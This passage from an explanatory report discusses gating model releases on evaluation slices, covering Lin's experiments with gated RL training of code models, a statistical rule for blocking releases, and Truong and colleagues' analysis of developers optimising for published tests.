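| GRPO alone | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with the gate | 4.7% | 20.4% |
| GRPO with early stopping | – | 17.0% |

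The gate helped the smaller model in four of five paired runs, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 8.9 points for the average improvement. It made no clear difference with the larger model. Early stopping and GRPO did better there, but the 22.2% comes from only three runs, with an interval of 14.1% to 28.0%. Lin also combined the two in three runs. Two improved on GRPO alone, while the third fell to zero in the final round.

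None of these methods clearly improved the 7-billion-parameter model. Lin reports that the untrained version scored 25.0% on a held-out Python test, higher than any average in the table. If the scores are comparable, the better methods limited the damage from training but didn't produce a model worth releasing.

The gate probably came too late. In the larger model's runs with REINFORCE alone, a single update accounted for an average of 78% of a round's fall from its peak, and accuracy typically collapsed around update 17 of 20. However, the score at each update covered only 16 answers to one randomly chosen problem, so some of the sudden drops may reflect a harder problem.

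A penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model didn't prevent the collapse either. In a separate test with longer rounds, the model ended three rounds at 7%, 10% and 8% with a fixed penalty, compared with 6%, 75% and 22% without it. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each new round to a model that had already deteriorated. These scores are noisy too, so they are better evidence that the penalty failed than that it did harm.

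The experiments don't test whether gating by slice works, because the gate used one score and the main failure was a collapse in that score, not a hidden regression. In one small additional experiment, a drop in C++ accuracy could override the gate. Its three runs ended with an average of 15.1% in Python, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary gate, a difference well within the noise. The comparison used only Python scores, so it doesn't show whether the gate protected C++.

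Lin separately tested finished 7-billion-parameter models on held-out problems in Python and C++.

| | Python | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, no gate | 45.6% | 17.8% |
| Three rounds, early version of the gate | 32.1% | 24.3% |
| Five rounds, no gate | 41.5% | 16.0% |
| Five rounds, with a gate | 26.8% | 15.2% |

After three rounds, the models trained with the gate were worse at Python and appeared better at C++, although the intervals for C++ overlap. After five rounds they had no advantage in C++. As in the non-English test, Lin gives no score for the untrained model, so we can't tell from the table whether training caused a loss.

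Lin also compared four pairs of models after ten rounds, each with one gated and one ungated model. In one pair, the ungated model was better at Python (18.1% versus 4.4%) and slightly worse at C++ (20.8% versus 22.9%). In another pair, the ungated model solved only 0.9% of the Python problems but 22.3% of the C++ ones. It had not lost its general ability to program, although the Python score alone would have suggested that it had.

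### Which slices should block a release?

Before a release, a developer can apply the rule that Lin wrote down for the full version of the gate. The rule chooses the option with the highest expected gain on the target, provided that

$$\Pr[\delta^j < -\epsilon] \le \alpha \quad \text{for every protected capability } j .$$

Here $\delta^j$ is the true change in capability $j$, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated loss, and $\alpha$ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Suppose the measured score on a slice falls by 1 point, with a standard error of 2, and the developer tolerates a loss of 3. If the errors are normally distributed and the developer has no other information, there is a 16% chance that the true loss exceeds 3 points. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the rule blocks the release. With four times as many questions and the same measured fall, the standard error would be 1, the risk would be 2.3%, and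 the rule would allow the release.

Lin's rule requires the developer to collect enough evidence that any loss is tolerable. If a rule blocked only statistically significant falls, a developer could pass more easily by testing the model on fewer questions, since even a ten-point fall isn't significant on a small test.

The rule becomes impractical if every slice can block a release. With a standard error of 1 point and the same tolerance, a slice on which performance hasn't changed has about a 9% chance of blocking the new version. The chance that at least one slice blocks a harmless update is 37% with five independent slices and 99% with 50. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but it would take about 17,000 questions per version in each slice if accuracy is near 70% and each version answers different questions. Comparing both versions on the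 same questions would require fewer.

It therefore makes sense to let a fall on any of a few well-measured slices block a release, and to investigate falls on the others. The strongest candidates for the first group are slices where a loss could cause serious harm or where users are unlikely to notice it. Wrong warnings about drug combinations meet both criteria, whereas a programmer can often see that generated code doesn't run.

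The tolerance should also reflect how many errors users will encounter. A two-point fall from 99% to 97% triples the number of errors, while a two-point fall from 50% to 48% increases it by only 4%. For a slice that is already very accurate, a limit on the proportional increase in errors is usually more informative than a limit in points.

Developers know their systems best, but they also benefit from releasing them, so they shouldn't be the only ones to choose which slices can block a release. Users and outside specialists can identify losses that the developers would consider minor. Whoever chooses should set the slices and tolerances before seeing the new version's results. Otherwise, a developer could decide that a slice was unimportant because the new model did badly on it.

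After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let testers' concerns block a launch, which is useful because some losses will fall outside every slice. If a slice fails, the developer could still release the new model and either keep the older version available or send that type of request to it. This costs more to run, and the system that sorts the requests will make mistakes, but it can preserve the gain for other users.

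### When protected slices become targets

Once a slice can block a release, developers have a reason to train for it. This is fine if the training improves the skill the slice represents. But developers may neglect skills that no slice covers, even if no test questions leak.

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society but wants a model that does well on all of them. The developer wants the highest test score and may know about tasks the evaluator has missed. The paper proves that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot guarantee the best result for society if it omits a relevant task. The proof constructs a case in which the omitted task matters a great deal, so it doesn't imply that every published test causes serious losses.

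They propose keeping the test secret and drawing its tasks at random. Suppose four equally important skills compete for a resource, like the four attributes in the earlier content recommender example. A published test of two skills rewards the developer for raising those two and letting the others fall to zero. If the developer thinks each of the four is equally likely to be tested, the best strategy is to develop them all equally, which is also best for society.

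A secret test can have this effect even if the evaluator has no tasks for two of the skills, as long as the developer believes those skills might be tested. For the same reason, secrecy has no effect if the developer correctly guesses which two skills the evaluator tests.

Repeated testing gradually reveals which skills appear. Truong and colleagues consider a developer who starts with accurate beliefs about what matters to society and learns from the test tasks after each round. If there are $F$ tasks in total and the developer has seen $m$ of them, counting repeats, the loss to society is at most

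$$\frac{4Bm}{m + F} ,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. Since the loss can never exceed $B$ anyway, this guarantee is useful only while $m$ is less than a third of $F$. With 400 tasks in total and eight revealed per round, it lasts for 16 rounds. Revealing one per round would extend it to 133, but a score based on one task is about 2.8 times as noisy as one based on eight.

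The evaluator therefore has to add neglected skills to the test as well as rotate the questions within the same slices. New questions prevent a model from memorising old answers, but the developer can still learn which skills the test covers. To find neglected skills, the evaluator can use evidence such as incident reports and reviews of which languages or types of reasoning are missing.

The researchers illustrated this with a simulation based on MMLU-Pro results, in which the evaluator initially knew four of eight skills. Without corrections, the loss to society kept growing over 200 rounds. When the evaluator shifted 10% or 20% of the test towards neglected areas each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. Revealing many tasks while making few corrections did worst, and Truong and colleagues note that many benchmarks work this way by default. But the simulation assumes that skills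 compete for a fixed capacity, so it can't show how much real developers sacrifice to do well on published tests.

Hidden slices are a reasonable addition to published ones, but Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private tests make it harder for the public to check an evaluator's work. The evaluator could make marking mistakes that nobody outside would find. Publishing each hidden slice after replacing it would let outsiders check past decisions without revealing the current test.

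Hidden slices also need a limit on repeated attempts. Suppose a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If a developer submits ten versions with the same fault, and their results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. Using new questions for each attempt wouldn't solve this, because each attempt is still another chance to pass by luck. The evaluator could limit the number of submissions or, when a version passes after earlier ones failed, require it to pass a second, larger test.
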